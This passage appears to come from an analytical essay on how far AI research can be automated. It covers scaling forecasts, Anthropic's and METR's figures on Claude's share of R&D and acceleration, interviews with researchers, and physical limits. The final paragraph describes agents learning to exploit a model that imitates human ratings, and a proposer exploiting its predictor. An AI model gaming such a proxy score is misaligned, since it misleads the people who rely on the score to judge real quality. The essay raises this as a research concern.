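Finally, results from small runs have to hold at the scale where people will use them. An agent that trains a small model to learn about a large one is using the small run as a forecast, so Bansal and colleagues' rule for forecasters applies. If gains at the two scales have a correlation of 0.7, picking the best small run captures about 70% of the gain that the best idea would give on the large model. Selecting ideas this way would also discard some that might work only on larger models. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, though these methods might work on more capable ones.

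Karpathy proposes that agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". If each stage has the same compute budget and a run takes ten times as much compute as at the stage before, an agent that can test 700 ideas at the first stage can test 70 at the second and 7 at the third. The budget for the fourth stage is too small for one full run, so the agent would have to save compute for a single run and predict which idea is most worth testing.

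## What laboratories and researchers report

In the agent trials, people had already picked the problem and set a time limit of hours or days. A laboratory's records also cover the rest of the job, including deciding which problems to work on and keeping the machines running. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Most are the company's measurements of its own product, made while it was preparing to go public.

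### How much of the work Claude does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates from the same figure that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

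Claude also handles some of the messy work that critics say Aschenbrenner left out of his description of research. In one case, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging flag triggered the crash. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days. Claude didn't have to handle any hardware, and each test was quick enough that it could find the answer by trial and error.

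In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the top three levels:

| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely | Roughly two thirds |
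| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, builds, tests and deploys | Nothing | 0% |

The AL3 figure is Anthropic's reported "more than 90%" for AL3 and above, minus the share above AL3. The AL4 share had been below 1% in February.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution. Anthropic's model was therefore grading its own contribution, using records that may omit decisions people made in conversation.

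The definitions matter more for the question of forecasting than the 26% does. At AL4 a person still supplies the prompt, so Claude can "lead" a task that somebody else decided was worth doing. Only AL5 includes choosing the problem in its definition, and Anthropic found no work at that level. OpenAI similarly aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

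### Who picks the next step

Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. In one of Anthropic's regular tests of the first kind of work, Claude has to make code that trains a small model run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude can time every version of the code and keep the fastest, so it has little need to forecast which changes will help.

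Anthropic has also tested the choice of the next research step, which is closer to experimental intuition:

1. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing.
2. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the solution. There were 129 such moments.
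3. It showed a model only the work before the detour and asked what to do next.
4. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, so almost any other suggestion had an advantage. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

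A real project contains both weak and strong decisions. If Mythos Preview beats the researcher on 64% of the weak ones and 20% of the strong ones, it would win more than half the time overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. Nobody has published that share. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same decisions.

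The test is also limited as evidence about forecasting, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to predict the outcome of the model's choice. The result therefore depends partly on the judge's own model of research.

Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising a dead end. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial failed at the last two. Anthropic argues that this may not slow progress much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also suspects that research taste is one more skill that models will lack for a time and then acquire. One reason to doubt the first argument is that, by Anthropic's own account, work with Claude has produced far more ideas and projects than the company can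 pursue, so somebody has to decide which ideas to drop without testing them.

### Twice the pace, perhaps

If AI does so much of the work, AI should be improving faster. Anthropic's estimates of this speed-up rose during the autumn. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document released with the model, put it at 1.5 times or more. The card for the later Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

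METR, an outside team, then worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It examined the company's data on training compute, staffing and results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

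METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old value. That is less than a doubling, but METR's uncertainty is wide enough to include one. Based on the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

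Several things could make the estimate too high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR itself thinks that such other causes played a larger part than AI assistance in late 2025. Readers can't settle the question themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

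Employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was four times. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated an average of about 12 times. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a gain in one person's output doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

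But both numbers could be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also cites, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the whole. If a share f of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

This equals 1.9 when f is about 0.52. So a twelvefold speedup on about half the work and none on the rest would produce METR's figure. The unchanged half would then take up more than 90% of the time, so speeding up the other half further would hardly help.

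The slow half could be time spent waiting for training runs or for people. Anthropic's study of its own staff suggests that at least some of it is waiting for people. Its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An agent may wait an hour for an approval that takes five seconds, so this doesn't show that agents need human judgement 80% of the time. However, hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on particular technical skills, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

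### What researchers expected in 2024

Researchers discussed the same divisions of labour in two sets of interviews from 2024, before agents could do much of the work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, who described their daily work, predicted how much of it AI would automate in five years, and judged some proposed tests. Four of them had worked on training or evaluating large language models.

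Six of the eight participants said that planning and forming hypotheses mattered enormously to a project, but their descriptions suggest that this work takes little time compared with engineering and debugging. All eight expected automation mainly in coding and debugging, with people still forming hypotheses and analyzing results. They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected that within five years agents would write and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. Another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

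The two optimists were right about coding but expected the change too late, since agents at Anthropic were doing this within two years. The upper bound of 50% looks too low, even if one discounts Anthropic staff's self-reports. The shared prediction about hypotheses and analysis has held up better so far, as Anthropic lists nearly the same tasks among those people still do better.

One participant doubted that researchers could hand over the coding. The participant argued that when you are doing something new, writing the code yourself makes you notice each decision, and you need that knowledge when something goes wrong. An Anthropic employee later described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If people acquire experimental intuition by working closely with their experiments, delegating the work to agents could weaken the judgement that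 laboratories still rely on people for.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times as much mental labour, while computing power grows at its usual rate.

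| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster |
| 2 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | A smaller boost than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster |

Nobody expected anything close to 900 times, and most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

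The researchers differed most on how much more they could learn from the same compute. Those who expected to learn little more argued that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, that noise in the results limits the benefit of choosing well, and that past experiments are only a partial guide to future ones. Another researcher thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than the rest. If so, choosing those few would be very valuable.

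Later tests favour the larger estimates, at least for small runs. Claude Opus 5 made much better forecasts when Wang and colleagues gave it the records, so past experiments can be a good guide when they come from the same setup. Bansal and colleagues found that a few ideas changed the score much more than the others, as expected under a power law. Nobody has tested Forethought's scenario itself, but METR's estimate of 1.9 times, with AI mostly assisting people, is already above what Researcher 1 expected over the first few years of full automation. The comparison is loose because METR measured benchmark scores. The five researchers were also all contacts of the interviewers, who warn that such people tend to expect fast progress.

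### Chips, power and buildings

Researchers in both sets of interviews named compute, a physical resource, as a limit. Anthropic lists chip production, electricity grid expansion and the capacity of the connections between chips as possible constraints on AI progress. Automated researchers can't fix a shortage of electrical transformers by writing code, however many there are. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

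This dependence limits how much research gets done but has little effect on what the researcher has to know. If a data centre opens six months late, an automated researcher has fewer GPU hours. It can respond by ranking its ideas more carefully, which requires a better research world model but not an understanding of construction. Research can therefore be fully automated without robots or human technicians. A company still needs one or the other, because building a data centre takes physical knowledge and somebody has to replace broken cards.

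The distinction is less clear for work that falls between the building and the training recipe. One of Owen's participants had reverse-engineered a chip's design to write faster code for it, and another spent much time on faults in large clusters that no paper would mention. Work like this requires a model of how hardware behaves, such as how long a chip takes to fetch data from different kinds of memory. An agent can learn that by running programs and timing them. Only an unusual fault, such as an overheating rack, would require knowledge of heat and airflow, and the agent would still get its evidence from a temperature log.

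### Runs that nobody repeats

Trial and error works badly at the largest scale. Liu points out that a researcher may get only one training run for an expensive model. The recipe has to come from smaller runs, and what works best at a small scale may not work best at a large one. One example from the researchers Forethought interviewed is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so someone who had tested it only on the early models might have dropped it.

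Suppose a laboratory has two recipes. At the smallest scale, the loss that more compute can still remove is 1.00 for recipe A and 1.05 for recipe B. This loss falls by 20% for A and 23% for B with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Recipe A | Recipe B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | A |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.809 | A |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.623 | B |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 0.479 | B |

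An agent that has enough compute for only the first two rows and keeps the recipe that scores better will choose A, and the final model will be about 7% worse on this measure than it would have been with B. An agent that notices that B's disadvantage shrinks from 5% to 1% can extrapolate the trend and choose B. But extrapolation also magnifies noise. If each of the four small-scale scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, an agent that extends the trend to the bottom row will still pick the wrong recipe about 13% of the time. More small-scale runs would reduce that risk, but they can't reveal a change that begins only at a larger scale.

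So a laboratory has to forecast here, whether it uses a person, a formula or a language model. One of the researchers thought AI might have better-calibrated intuitions than people about what to try at large scale. The published tests can't yet confirm this, since most of the language model forecasts they measured were about small or short runs.

Large runs do give some feedback. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so its researchers saw the outcome of one before they had finished the next. Engineers also see intermediate results during a run and can stop it, return to a saved copy and change a setting. But two successive models usually differ in many ways, so if the later one is better, the laboratory can't tell from those two runs which change caused the improvement.

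### Robots, laboratories and people

The argument from digital work is weakest when the research aims at something outside the computer. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that robotics is severely limited by how slowly people can collect real-world data, and that protein folding and the control of fusion reactors also need such data to check progress. An automated researcher could write a hundred training recipes for a robot hand in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for tests on a physical hand.

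Automating AI research doesn't by itself make AI good at fields where records of practice are missing. A surgeon's notes describe an operation but leave out most of what the surgeon's hands did. A better optimizer can learn more from the notes, but it can't recover movements that nobody recorded. Anthropic concedes a similar limit in medicine, where no system, however intelligent, can observe a drug's effects over decades before those decades have passed.

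The best reply is that automated researchers could work on the shortage itself by designing better simulators, finding methods that learn from fewer examples, and planning which data to collect. The same interviewee thought that abundant mental labour should be used to speed up physical feedback, for instance with laboratories built for machines instead of human staff. Anthropic expects that robotics might follow quickly once AI can improve itself.

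This reply makes it plausible that the shortage is temporary, but even if it is, someone has to build the laboratories and gather the data. How quickly that happens depends on machines, permits and patients as well as on intelligence. Simulators help only as far as they match reality, and checking that requires real measurements. Neither the objection nor the reply is a reason to think that an AI system needs a body to improve how a language model is trained.

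Research for human users is a more awkward case because it looks digital. A chat model's answers exist only on a computer, but their effects, such as helping someone learn or leaving them overconfident, occur in people. Laboratories can ask people to rate answers, or train another model to imitate the ratings and produce a score in seconds. An agent that improves this score may be learning to exploit the imitating model, as the proposer in LM2LM learned to exploit its predictor. Checking for this requires new evidence from real people, which accumulates only as fast as they live and learn. A forecaster for such research would need a model of human behaviour, and a model of physics would help it little.
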